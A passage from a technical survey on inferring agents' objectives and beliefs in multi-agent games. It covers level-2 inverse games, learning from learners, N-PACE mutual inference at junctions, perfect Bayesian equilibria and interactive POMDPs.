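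Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *What Do Agents Think Others Would Do?*, a later version of their paper on level-2 inverse games, call this *level-1* inference. In *level-2* inference, the observer estimates each agent's objective and also what that agent believes about the others' objectives. With two agents, there are four parameters to infer instead of two:

- θ¹ and θ², the agents' own objectives
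- θ^(1,2), what agent 1 believes about agent 2's objective
- θ^(2,1), what agent 2 believes about agent 1's objective.

Each agent solves the game it thinks it is playing and carries out its own part of the solution. Agent 1 uses its own objective, θ¹, and its estimate of agent 2's objective, θ^(1,2), while agent 2 uses θ² and θ^(2,1). The observer therefore sees agent 1's part of the solution to one game and agent 2's part of the solution to another. Each agent also plans as if the other knew its objective, so the modeled agents themselves make the expert assumption. The model leaves out deeper beliefs, such as what agent 1 thinks agent 2 believes about agent 1.

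The observer infers the parameters using the same kind of search as the maximum likelihood method for inverse dynamic games. For each guess, however, the observer solves a separate imagined game for every agent and compares only that agent's own part of the solution with the observations.

Level-1 inference is the special case of level-2 inference in which all the agents believe the same thing about everyone's objectives, so the best level-2 solution always fits at least as well. A better fit alone is weak evidence that the inferred beliefs are right, because the level-2 model has twice as many parameters and so has more ways to fit the data.

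Khan and colleagues also calculate how badly level-1 inference can do. They use linear-quadratic games, in which the agents' states change linearly and their costs are quadratic. The equilibrium of such a game solves a set of linear equations with a matrix M that depends on the objectives. If the data come from agents with mistaken beliefs, the smallest squared error that level-1 inference can achieve is at most:

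½ Σ { [σ_max(M_i − M) / σ_min(M)] × ‖z_i‖ }²

The sum runs over the agents. M is the matrix for the game with everyone's true objectives, M_i is the matrix for the game that agent i imagines, and z_i is the solution of that imagined game. The largest singular value, σ_max, measures how far the imagined game is from the true one. The smallest, σ_min, measures how strongly such differences can affect the solution. If every agent's beliefs are correct, the bound is zero.

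They also give a lower bound, meant to show that some error is unavoidable when the agents' beliefs differ. But it compares the games only through the equations for the agents' controls, and the objectives do not appear in those equations, so the bound as stated is always zero. Mistaken beliefs also do not always cause a prediction error, as the neighbours' first week shows. The stronger evidence comes from simulated two-player games, where the error of level-1 inference grew as the agents' beliefs diverged, while level-2 inference did much better.

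Level-2 inference is harder because its error function is not convex. A convex function's value halfway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points, and a search that always moves downhill cannot get stuck above the minimum. Khan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error is 0.0612 at one set of parameters and 0.6025 at another. The error at the midpoint is 0.4041, which is above the average of 0.332. A search can therefore settle on the wrong beliefs even when the data are perfect.

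Several combinations of objective and belief may also explain the same behaviour equally well. In the garden example, a neighbour who works 4/3 hours could have θ = 1 and believe that the other's θ is 0, or could have θ = 0.5 and believe that the other's θ is 1. An observer could tell these apart by seeing the neighbours again with the same beliefs but a different k. Khan and colleagues do not settle when an observer can recover level-2 parameters in general.

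### Deadlock in a lane change

Khan and colleagues simulated two cars side by side on a road with two 2-metre-wide lanes. Both drivers wanted to be in the middle of the first lane, 1 metre from the edge. The second car started in the other lane and had to keep 2 metres away from the first. Across 64 simulations, each driver's belief about where the other wanted to be ranged from 0.5 to 4 metres from the edge.

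When both beliefs were correct, the second car changed lanes successfully. It often did so when beliefs were mistaken too, although sometimes only by swerving abruptly. In other runs, the cars drove alongside each other for a while before the second car changed lanes, and in some it still had not changed lanes when the simulation ended after 15 seconds. An observer who assumed that the drivers understood each other could easily conclude that both wanted to stay where they were.

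They then tested whether an observer could recover the mistaken beliefs from noisy measurements of the cars' positions. The test run began with a deadlock and ended with a lane change. At first, both level-1 and level-2 inference wrongly estimated that the drivers' targets were near the centre of the road. Once the second car began to change lanes, both methods correctly revised their estimates to 1 metre. Level-2 inference also recovered the second driver's mistaken belief about the first.

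The observer correctly inferred that the first driver expected the other car to stay on the far side of the road, but its estimate of that belief never reached the true value. By then, the cars were so far apart that the first driver's belief hardly affected how she drove, so changing the estimate no longer improved the fit. The same thing happens in the garden example as k approaches zero, because each neighbour's work then depends only on their own θ. The observer used only the latest 1.5 seconds of data at each update, so the more informative movements from the deadlock had dropped out. A longer record might have helped, but the method treats beliefs as fixed within each window, which becomes less realistic as the window gets longer.

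### Reconstructing beliefs from what each agent saw

MIRL-ToM takes a different approach to the same problem. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, assume that teammates start out knowing little about each other and learn by watching. The observer works in two phases:

1. List some possible reward functions, called profiles, for each agent. Starting from a prior over the profiles, use Bayes' rule after every recorded action to work out what a teammate could have concluded about the agent by then.
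2. Infer each agent's reward separately with a single-agent IRL method. While doing so, simulate the teammate according to the beliefs from phase 1 at each moment.

MIRL-ToM infers what agent 1 believes about agent 2 from agent 2's actions, assuming that agent 1 interpreted them correctly. A level-2 inverse game infers this belief from agent 1's own behaviour. MIRL-ToM can therefore follow a belief that changes throughout the interaction, but it would miss a mistake that agent 1 carried over from an earlier encounter, unless the observer built that mistake into the prior. Level-2 inference could detect such a mistake if it affected agent 1's behaviour strongly enough.

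Wu and colleagues tested MIRL-ToM on a simulated search-and-rescue task. A medic and an explorer search a grid for victims, and both must be present to evacuate one. Each reward function is a weighted sum of features, and the observer had 16 recordings of 25 steps. In the main experiment, the agents knew each other's rewards, but the method did not use this. The table shows the explorer's true and inferred weights.

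| Feature of the explorer's reward | True weight | Inferred, using the medic's true reward | Inferred, true reward among the profiles | Inferred, true reward not among the profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a medic who calls for help | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The weights were inaccurate even when the observer used the medic's true reward, so not all of the error came from uncertainty about beliefs. Wu and colleagues point out that different rewards can lead to similar behaviour, and the inferred rewards did reproduce much of what the agents had done. To measure this, Wu and colleagues compared how often each feature occurred in the recordings and in new simulations using the inferred rewards, then added up the differences. For the medic, the total was 4.5 when the true rewards were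 missing from the profiles and 7.5 when they were included. New simulations using the true rewards gave a total of 2.4, which was due to random variation alone.

The choice of profiles strongly affects the inference. When the observer assumed that each agent always believed its teammate had the opposite of its real goals, the inferred weights never settled. The IRL step then had to fit cooperative behaviour as a response to a teammate working against the task.

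In a final test, the agents did have to learn about each other. Each started by considering three profiles equally likely: the teammate's true reward, its opposite and random behaviour. The total differences were 2.6 for both the medic and the explorer, so MIRL-ToM reproduced the behaviour well. But Wu and colleagues did not use the same recordings to test a method that assumes the agents know each other's rewards, so the test does not show how much dropping that assumption helped.

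## Treating the other agents as learners

An agent that rejects the expert assumption has to interpret the others' actions as those of learners. In the simplest version of this problem, an observer watches one learner without acting. The learner's behaviour changes as she learns a task, such as driving a new circuit, but her reward function stays the same. An observer who assumed she was an expert would mistake her errors for preferences. For example, a chess beginner may avoid a strong opening only because she still plays the resulting positions badly.

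### Reading a reward from improvement

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, infer the reward from how the learner's policy changes. They assume that she improves by a particular rule. She works out the value of each action on the assumption that she will afterwards carry on as she does now, and then applies the noisy-choice rule to those values. If π₁ is her old policy and π₂ her new one, this reward explains the change:

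R(s, a) = (1/β) { log π₂(a | s) + γ E[D(s′)] }

D(s′) = Σ π₁(a′ | s′) log( π₁(a′ | s′) / π₂(a′ | s′) )

The sum runs over the actions a′, and D measures how much her policy has changed in the next state. Once her policy stops changing, D is zero, and the result is one of the rewards that Cao and colleagues' formula gives for an agent with a fixed policy.

The inferred reward matches the true one up to potential shaping. Seeing more improvements does not remove this ambiguity, because potential shaping leaves them all unchanged. So a learner reveals as much about the reward as a noisy expert does, but the observer does not have to wait for her to finish learning and can outperform her. In a small grid world, a learner's random starting policy scored −19.7, and her policy after one improvement scored 0.72. From these two policies alone, Jacq and colleagues recovered a reward that led to the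 best possible score, 5.68.

They then tested learners who did not follow the assumed rule. The observer saw 1,000 actions from each policy instead of the policy itself, and assumed the wrong amount of noise.

| How the learner improved | Policies observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the assumed rule | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration, a related rule | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
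| Q-learning, which adjusts its estimated values after every action | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than every learner except the one using Q-learning. On three of four simulated robot tasks, the observer's improvement over the learner's first observed policy was 40–54% larger than the learner's own. On the fourth, a hopping robot, the observer did worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

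A learner's policy does not always improve from one step to the next. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that she adjusts her policy in the direction that raises her expected total reward fastest. If her reward is a weighted sum of known features, each adjustment gives equations that are linear in the weights θ:

x_(t+1) − x_t = c_t G_t θ

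Here x holds the numbers that define her policy, c_t is her learning rate, and G_t shows how the expected total of each feature changes with each of those numbers. Suppose a single number defines a driver's policy, and raising it increases her expected total speed by 2 per unit and her expected total risk by 1 per unit. If her learning rate is 0.1 and she raises the number by 0.1, then 2θ_speed + θ_risk = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, so the observer needs at least one more step, taken where the trade-off between speed and risk differs.

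The method, called LOGEL, finds the weights by least squares. If the learning rates are unknown, it alternates between estimating them and estimating the weights. The observer can then recover only the relative weights, because doubling every learning rate and halving every weight leaves the steps unchanged.

In a grid world, LOGEL recovered the reward weights of four kinds of learner, only one of which used a standard gradient method. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner. LOGEL also found a good reward for the hopping robot, but Ramponi and colleagues built that reward from two features chosen in advance, distance moved and effort, while Jacq and colleagues' method had to fit a neural network. The comparison therefore does not show which learning assumption is better.

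Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, combine gradient learning with a neural-network reward. Their method requires the learning rate to be small and known to the observer. Because the learner keeps updating, each policy produces very little data, so they pool recordings from consecutive policies and treat them as coming from one policy. Larger pools contain more data but mix policies that differ more. According to their error bound, the best pool is smaller when the learner changes faster, which makes a fast learner's reward harder to infer.

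### What a learner's choices can reveal

These methods rely on a particular learning rule. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how much an observer can infer under more general assumptions. Their example is a service that recommends films to a viewer who is still discovering what she likes. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses an action and sees its reward. The observer sees only her actions and has to predict the whole reward function before each round.

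They consider two kinds of learner. Over T rounds, a *no-regret* learner earns at most f(T) less than the best single action would have earned, where f(T) grows more slowly than T. Her average shortfall per round therefore goes to zero. A *Boltzmann* learner applies the noisy-choice rule to her current estimate of the rewards. Her estimates approach the truth fast enough that their total error also grows more slowly than T, but she never stops choosing noisily.

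The observer's error can mean three things, each added up over all the rounds:

- *Best-response distance* is the reward someone would lose by taking the action that looks best under the prediction.
- *KL divergence* measures how far the choice probabilities implied by the predicted reward are from those implied by the true one.
- The *ℓ∞ norm* is the largest error in the predicted reward of any single action.

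A useful guarantee keeps the total error growing more slowly than T. For choices that do not affect later rounds, the results are:

| What the observer tries to predict | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action (best-response distance) | Guarantee | Conjecture |
| The probability of every action (KL divergence) | Impossible | Conjecture |
| The reward of every action (ℓ∞ norm) | Impossible | Guarantee |

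An observer can predict a no-regret learner's best action by assigning a reward of 1 to her latest action and 0 to all the others. With rewards between 0 and 1, anyone who acted on these predictions would lose at most 1 in the first round and then repeat the learner's choices one round late, for a total loss of at most 1 + f(T).

Her other preferences can stay hidden forever. Suppose the viewer can choose between a thriller and a comedy, and always picks the thriller. She has no regret if the thriller is worth 1 and the comedy 0, and none if both are worth 0.5. Her choices are the same in both cases, so in every round, any prediction of either film's value is off by at least 0.25 in one of the cases. A learner who explores first might reveal more, but the no-regret condition does not require her to explore.

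A Boltzmann learner's mistakes carry extra information, as a noisy expert's do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use her overall frequencies up to that point, p(a), to estimate the rewards:

R(a) = (1/β) [log p(a) − average of log p over all actions] + constant

The observer has to know β and the sum of the rewards, which fixes the constant. Suppose the thriller is worth 1 more than the comedy and β = 1. For the first 100 evenings, the viewer thinks they are equally good and picks each half the time. After that, she knows the difference and picks the thriller 73% of the time. From the average frequencies, the observer would estimate the difference as 0.47 after 200 evenings and 0.90 after 1,100, because the early evenings have less influence on the average as more evenings are added. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the bound on the observer's total error grows only slightly faster,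 roughly as √(T log T). The bound is also inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, because the observer has little evidence about options that the learner hardly ever chooses.

The guarantee for the rewards of all the actions implies a guarantee for the best action, though a weaker one than conjectured. If no predicted reward is off by more than e, then choosing the action with the highest predicted reward loses at most 2e. A similar argument covers the choice probabilities. The conjectured rate for the best action is proportional to β√(AT) for A actions and would not depend on how rare the rarest action is.

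Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the same pattern of results for choices that affect later states, and claim that copying now guarantees a loss of at most f(T) plus the number of states. This bound fails in some environments. Suppose the first action leads permanently to either a good state or a bad one. A learner who happens to choose the good state has no regret. The observer must make its first prediction before seeing her choose, and if acting on it leads to the bad state, copying her later actions does not help.

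To infer most of what someone wants, an observer therefore needs a specific model of how she learns and what mistakes she makes, beyond knowing that she learns well.

### When every observer is also a learner

*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends Jacq and colleagues' method to Markov games in which every agent learns and observes at the same time. In each round, the agents play with fixed policies, learn the average value of their own actions, and then all update by the same rule as before. While the others' policies stay fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so Jacq and colleagues' formula gives its reward, averaged over the others' actions, up to potential shaping.

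When everyone updates at once, an agent's new policy may be worse than its old one, because it responds to policies the others have just abandoned. The inference still works, since it depends only on the update rule and not on whether the update helped. Unlike most methods for outside observers, it also does not require the agents to be in equilibrium.

The theory covers any number of agents, but the only test had two, on a 3 × 3 grid. Both wanted to reach a corner, and each also wanted to stay either close to the other or far away. After ten rounds, the average correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.54 when both agents wanted to keep apart and 0.44 when only one did. These correlations partly reflect the shared wish to reach the corner. In a separate comparison, rewards inferred in one setting correlated at 0.47–0.55 with the correct reward and at 0.32–0.40 with the reward from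 the other setting.

Caliskan and colleagues' agents do not need to know each other's rewards to act. Each learns from experience which of its own actions work, and inferring the rewards does not affect how it acts. In mutual inference, an agent's estimates of the others' rewards affect how it acts, which affects what the others infer about it.

In *Who to Blame?*, Liu, Zhang and Tomizuka (2016) showed that conventional learning can make a group of robots unstable when each is inferring the others' objectives, because each robot ignores the others' imperfect knowledge. The title refers to the question a robot faces when another does something unexpected, which is whether its own estimate of the other robot is wrong or the other robot acted on a wrong estimate of it.

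*Multi-Agent Coordination and Control under Information Asymmetry* (Kambam, 2018) describes a solution in which all the robots run the same learning algorithm from the same initial estimates. Each robot knows its own objective, but also estimates it as the others would in order to understand what they believe about it. Each robot can then correct for the others' mistakes, and all of them learn the true objectives within two time steps.

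The speed comes from a restrictive setting in which each robot plans only one step ahead. Kambam extended the idea to robots that plan indefinitely far ahead, if their motion is linear. The robots' estimates approach the true values gradually. In experiments with two real robots moving as if they carried a load together, this version balanced the load and resisted disturbances better than the one-step version.

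### How N-PACE works

N-PACE, the method of Soltanian and Zhang, applies the same principle to nonlinear motion and plans that cover several seconds. The first driver knows her own objective parameter, θ₁. She also keeps two estimates: θ̂₂, her estimate of the second driver's parameter, and θ̂₁, her record of what he currently believes about hers. In each time step she does the following:

1. Solve the game with the parameters θ₁ and θ̂₂, and carry out her part of the solution, a₁ = π₁(s; θ₁, θ̂₂).
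2. Solve the game again with θ̂₁ and θ̂₂. This predicts his action, π₂(s; θ̂₁, θ̂₂), and also gives the action he expects from her, π₁(s; θ̂₁, θ̂₂).
3. Observe his actual action, a₂.
4. Update both estimates to reduce the two prediction errors:

θ̂₂ ← θ̂₂ − c × [π₂(s; θ̂₁, θ̂₂) − a₂] × ∂π₂/∂θ̂₂

θ̂₁ ← θ̂₁ − c × [π₁(s; θ̂₁, θ̂₂) − a₁] × ∂π₁/∂θ̂₁

Here c is the learning rate, and the derivatives show how each predicted action changes with the estimate. The first update revises her estimate of his objective. The second reproduces the update he is making to his estimate of hers at the same time. Under the expert assumption, she would use θ₁ instead of θ̂₁ to predict his action and would not need the second update.

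To solve each game, N-PACE starts from a guess at both cars' trajectories. Near those trajectories, it approximates the game by one with linear motion and quadratic costs, which has an exact solution. It uses that solution as the next guess and repeats until the trajectories stop changing. The result is a local equilibrium, meaning neither driver can gain by a small change. To save time, N-PACE computes the derivatives in step 4 from the last approximate game, without accounting for how a different estimate would have changed the trajectories. In their experiments, Soltanian and Zhang replaced the simple update in step 4 with a Bayesian one that also tracks how uncertain each estimate is.

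The two drivers never exchange their estimates, but they have the same pair at every step because they start with the same values of θ̂₁ and θ̂₂, see the same positions and actions, and apply the same updates. The updates don't contain either driver's true parameter, which only affects the actions that both drivers see. The pair plays the same role as the shared belief in an assistance game, but here it covers two objectives, and each driver knows only one of them.

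In the garden example, both neighbours have θ = 1 and both estimates start at 0, so the first neighbour predicts that the second will work 0 hours, then sees her work 4/3. The derivative is 1/(1 − k²), which is also 4/3. With c = 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.2 × 4/3 × 4/3 ≈ 0.36. The error shrinks by another 36% each week after that, and is about 0.01 after ten weeks. With c = 0.5625, the estimate is exactly right after one week. With c above 1.125, every correction overshoots by more than the previous error, and the estimates diverge. Tracking the other agent's beliefs therefore removes the bias but does not guarantee that the estimates converge.

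N-PACE drops the expert assumption when it interprets the other driver's actions but keeps it when it plans. The game in step 1 uses θ₁, so its solution includes a second driver who responds to the first driver's true parameter. In the first week of the garden example, the first neighbour plans as if the second will work 2/3 of an hour, although she predicts 0 hours in step 2. Similarly, an aggressive driver may go because she expects the other driver to yield to her aggression, when he still believes she is cautious. This inconsistency disappears as θ̂₁ approaches θ₁, but the first moments at a junction may matter most.

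### Three simulated encounters

Soltanian and Zhang compared N-PACE with the expert assumption and with full information in the lunar lander, lane-merging and junction simulations. With N-PACE, both pilots' estimates of the landing site converged to the true values, and the lander came down close to the site.

In the lane-merging example, drivers are rated from 0 (most aggressive) to 100 (most cautious). Each driver first estimated the other at 100, but the true values were 5 for the driver already in the lane and 80 for the merging driver. With N-PACE, both estimates quickly reached the true values and the merging car yielded, slightly later than it would have with full information.

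Only the junction simulation covers more than a single encounter. Soltanian and Zhang simulated the same 300 pairs of drivers under each condition. Each driver had an aggressiveness value between 20 and 50 and made 50 decisions.

| What the drivers do | Collisions in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Know each other's aggressiveness | 0 |
| Make the expert assumption | 12 |
| Use N-PACE | 4 |
| Use N-PACE with signalling, η = 0.1 | 1 |
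| Use N-PACE with signalling, η = 1 | 0 |
| Use N-PACE with signalling, η = 10 | 0 |

They attribute the four remaining collisions to the time N-PACE needs to converge, which depends partly on how informative the drivers' movements are.

The signalling versions use the fact that a driver who knows the other's learning rule can predict how her own action will change his estimate of her. Each driver adds a penalty to her cost:

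η × (θ̂₁ after his next update − θ₁)²

The larger the weight η, the more she is willing to change her driving to correct his estimate. Ideally she would consider all his future updates, but predicting each one means solving another game, so Soltanian and Zhang include only the next one.

In the first week of the garden example, with c = 0.2, the first neighbour would normally work 1.33 hours, which would raise the other neighbour's estimate of her to 0.36. With η = 1 she would work 1.49 hours and raise it to 0.40, and with η = 10 she would work 2.34 hours and raise it to 0.62. She exaggerates, much as the human in an assistance game does when teaching the robot. Once the estimate is correct, the penalty is zero, so she has no reason to exaggerate further. The penalty assumes that each agent wants the other to know the truth, which is not always the case.

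In the simulations, a larger η gave more accurate estimates. The collision counts are too small to show which value of η is safest. Even zero collisions in 300 independent runs would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1%. The runs also covered only one type of junction, and each simulated driver used exactly the learning rule the other expected.

### If the learning rule or starting point is wrong

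Soltanian and Zhang do not prove that N-PACE converges, and they did not test it with a partner whose learning rule or initial estimates differed from those it assumed. They argue that shared initial estimates are a reasonable assumption when designers build the agents to work together, or when there is a strong prior about how aggressive drivers are. Neither condition is certain to hold when the partner is a person, and the "human" in the lander simulation was a program.

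The garden example shows one way this could go wrong. Let c = 0.5625, so that each neighbour would learn the truth in one week if the assumptions held. Suppose the second neighbour's estimate of the first starts at 0, but the first neighbour believes it starts at 0.5. The first neighbour then attributes too much of the second's work to keeping up, and infers θ₂ = 0.75 instead of 1. The following week the second neighbour, who thinks the first has already learned the truth, misreads her and infers θ₁ = 0.875. The error passes back and forth but halves each time, so a wrong starting point does little lasting harm here.

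A wrong learning rule can be more serious. Suppose the second neighbour never learns and always believes that θ₁ = 0. After the first week, the first neighbour correctly infers that θ₂ = 1, but she also assumes that the second has learned the true value of θ₁. When the second neighbour again works only 4/3 hours, the first lowers her estimate of θ₂ to 0.5, and it stays there. The expert assumption would cause the same permanent error. If the second neighbour does learn, but more slowly than expected, the estimate is too low until she catches up.

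The two neighbours' records can also diverge if the neighbours do not see the same things. N-PACE assumes that both agents observe every position and action exactly. Two cars with separate, noisy sensors would update their estimates from different data, so neither could reproduce the other's calculation.

An agent could also try to infer the learning rule. LOGEL does this in a limited way by estimating learning rates, but its observer only watches, whereas a driver's actions influence what the other driver learns. Soltanian and Zhang leave unknown learning rules to future work and suggest that neural networks could learn from data how people update their beliefs.

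### Faster updates, with fixed objectives

N-PACE has to solve two games at every step. Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, avoid solving a game for each update. A differential game is a dynamic game in continuous time. When a player behaves optimally in such a game, the total cost that still lies ahead falls exactly as fast as the player is incurring cost:

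current cost per second + rate of change of remaining cost = 0

The method represents both the current cost and the remaining cost as weighted sums of known features, so every measurement gives an equation that is linear in the unknown weights. A second set of equations requires the player's current action to be the best available. Because behaviour does not reveal the overall scale of the costs, the method fixes one weight in advance.

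The method starts with a Gaussian prior over the weights and treats any deviation from the equations as Gaussian noise. The posterior is then also Gaussian, and a short formula updates it after each measurement. The learner can be one of the players or an outside observer, and doesn't need to store earlier data.

In a simulated game with four state variables, Bianchin and colleagues used the first 30 measurements of one player to predict that player's actions over six seconds. The average prediction closely followed the true actions. They also drew 10,000 sets of weights from the posterior, simulated the motion each would produce, and calculated a range containing all the trajectories. With 99% confidence, a new trajectory drawn from the posterior has at most a 5.31% probability of leaving this range. The guarantee does not apply to a real player whose behaviour does not fit the model. In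 a second simulation, with nonlinear motion, the estimates were accurate in the states the players had visited and remained uncertain elsewhere.

The prior was favourable in these tests because it was centred on the average of the distribution from which the true costs were drawn. There were no experiments with people.

The method also assumes that the players are already in a Nash equilibrium and that their policies do not change. If the other player is still learning, the method treats the changes in that player's behaviour as noise. Its uncertainty about the weights can never increase from one update to the next, however badly the new data fit, so that uncertainty can become small even when the estimate is based on the other player's early misunderstandings. Bianchin and colleagues suggest letting the objectives drift over time, which would stop old data from dominating the estimate. But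 when a driver brakes because he has just realised that the other will not stop, this version would attribute the braking to a change in his objective.

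## Beliefs about beliefs and the cost of exact mutual inference

Without the shared starting estimates and learning rule that N-PACE relies on, two drivers face an endless regress of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

The garden example shows how these beliefs affect behaviour. Each neighbour does best by working θ hours plus k times the hours she expects the other to work. Substituting one neighbour's rule into the other's repeatedly gives:

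a₁ = θ₁ + k E₁[θ₂] + k² E₁E₂[θ₁] + k³ E₁E₂E₁[θ₂] + …

E₁[θ₂] is the first neighbour's estimate of θ₂, and E₁E₂[θ₁] is her estimate of the second neighbour's estimate of θ₁. Each further level of belief has k times the weight of the level before it. The tenth level has a weight of 0.001 when k = 0.5, but 0.35 when k = 0.9. To infer θ₁ from a₁, an observer has to know or assume the value of every other term that matters.

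### Types and a common prior

In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to specify the whole series of beliefs about beliefs at once. Each player has a *type*, which covers all the private information relevant to their decisions. The types follow a probability distribution that every player knows, called the *common prior*, and each player sees only their own type. Everyone can then work out what a player of any type would believe about the others, what the others would believe about those beliefs, and so on. An assistance game uses the same method, but only the human has a private type.

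In the garden, suppose each θ is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Before anyone acts, every expectation in the series is 0.5. With k = 0.5, the terms after θ₁ add up to 0.5, so a keen neighbour works 1.5 hours and an indifferent one works 0.5.

The same approach works at the junction. Suppose each driver is equally likely to be ordinary or aggressive, and β = 10. As before, if both cars go, the outcome is worth 0 to an ordinary driver and 0.8 to an aggressive one. If the other car goes with probability q, then for an ordinary driver going is worth 0.5 − q more than yielding, and for an aggressive driver it is worth 0.5 − 0.2q more. The noisy-choice rule turns these differences into probabilities of going. If both drivers follow the same policy, the average of the two probabilities must equal q, which happens only at q ≈ 0.61. An ordinary driver then goes 25% of the time and an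 aggressive one 98% of the time, so seeing a driver go raises the probability that the driver is aggressive from 0.50 to 0.80.

However, two strangers may not share a prior. Their beliefs are then also private information and have to be part of their types. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) point out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* that such a type may contain infinitely many nested beliefs.

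### Policies and beliefs that fit each other

In a longer interaction, the players' beliefs change as they watch each other. The standard solution concept is then *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which specifies a policy for every agent and a belief for every situation the agent might face. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, define it by two requirements. For agents with fixed private parameters, they are:

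- **Sequential rationality.** After every history, each agent's policy maximises its expected remaining reward, given its current belief and the others' policies.
- **Consistency.** Beliefs follow Bayes' rule whenever the observed action had a positive probability:

b′(θ_j) ∝ b(θ_j) × π_j(a_j | h, θ_j)

Here h is the history that all the agents have seen. If an agent takes an action that has zero probability under its policy, Bayes' rule is undefined, and the others may adopt any belief that does not contradict the known facts.

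The first requirement depends on the beliefs and the second on the policies, so the two must be solved together. Suppose the same two drivers will meet again tomorrow. An ordinary driver might go today so that the other expects aggression and yields tomorrow. But if ordinary drivers do this, going becomes weaker evidence of aggression, so they gain less by it. An equilibrium has to balance these effects.

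Ouyang and colleagues call this transmission of private information through actions *signalling*. It occurs even when the information affects only the payoff of the agent who holds it, because others can use it to predict what that agent will do next. A driver's aggressiveness is an example. When the private information no longer matters to anyone's future payoff, there is no signalling, and one can work out the beliefs before the policies.

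### Computing an equilibrium

With four possible accelerations per driver, each step has 16 joint actions. After five steps there are more than a million possible histories, and an equilibrium has to specify what each type of driver would do after every one.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. For closely related concepts, the extra requirements do not make the worst case harder. *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) shows that finding a quasi-proper equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players. This places it among the hardest problems in the class PPAD, along with finding a two-player Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for these problems. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) proves a similar equivalence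 with Nash equilibrium for approximate versions with three or more players.

The available algorithms therefore restrict the problem. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, adapt a method that repeatedly shifts each decision towards the actions that would have done better, while keeping the beliefs consistent. It accepts any finite two-player game, but they prove convergence only for zero-sum games, though it also performed well in experiments on two classes of non-zero-sum games. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) simplifies the bids enough to solve an auction backwards from its last round, then bounds what a bidder could gain by deviating in the original auction.

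Agents can also reduce the work by replacing the history with a public belief, which is the probability of each combination of private types given what everyone has seen, like the shared table of driver types in Chen and colleagues' model. Each agent then acts on the public belief and its own type. According to *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (2018), this reduces the computation for some classes of game from double-exponential in the number of steps to linear. But each step still requires finding policies and beliefs that fit each other at every possible public belief. *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (2015) guarantees an equilibrium of this form only if these problems have solutions, and Ouyang and colleagues prove existence only for a subclass of their games.

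### When the agents share a reward

Agents that share a reward may still each know something the others do not. For example, two cooks might prepare one meal for two guests, with each cook knowing only one guest's tastes. Researchers model such teams with a decentralised POMDP, which has states, actions and transitions like a Markov game, one reward function for the whole team, and separate observations for each agent.

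Each agent has to plan for every sequence of observations it might receive. With two actions and two possible observations per step, an agent has 128 plans for three steps and about 2 billion for five. Two agents planning for five steps therefore have roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein et al., 2002) shows that planning over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and unlike most hardness results, this one does not depend on an unproved conjecture. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) identifies easier special cases, some of which take only polynomial time. For every class it considers, letting the agents communicate leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged.

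The coordinator from the assistance game can also reduce the number of policies to compare here. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) give an example with two controllers who both see a shared bit. Each also sees a private bit and chooses a bit as its action. A policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of shared and private bits, so each controller has 16 policies and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator sees only the shared bit and gives each controller a rule for responding to its private bit. Each controller has four possible rules, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in total.

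The coordinator has more combinations of rules to choose from when both sides have private information. If two drivers each have four possible types and four accelerations, there are 4⁴ = 256 rules for assigning an acceleration to each type, and so 65,536 pairs of rules at every step. If only one driver had a private type, there would be 1,024 combinations, since the other driver would need only one of four accelerations. The coordinator's belief must also cover everything the agents remember privately, as *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) explains. If types are the only private information, this is a belief about the types alone, but drivers with separate sensors keep making private observations that the belief must also cover.

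The coordinator also still needs the agents to share a reward, which the drivers at the junction do not.

### Interactive POMDPs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid equilibrium altogether. They take the point of view of a single agent, i, who forms beliefs about another agent, j, and chooses the best response to what j will probably do. In their *interactive POMDP*, the hidden state includes j's mind as well as the physical world:

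interactive state = (s, b_j, θ_j)

Here, s is the physical state, b_j is j's belief, and θ_j is j's objective parameter. The full model also specifies what j can do and observe. Agent i can't see or directly alter j's mind, so j's belief changes only through what j observes.

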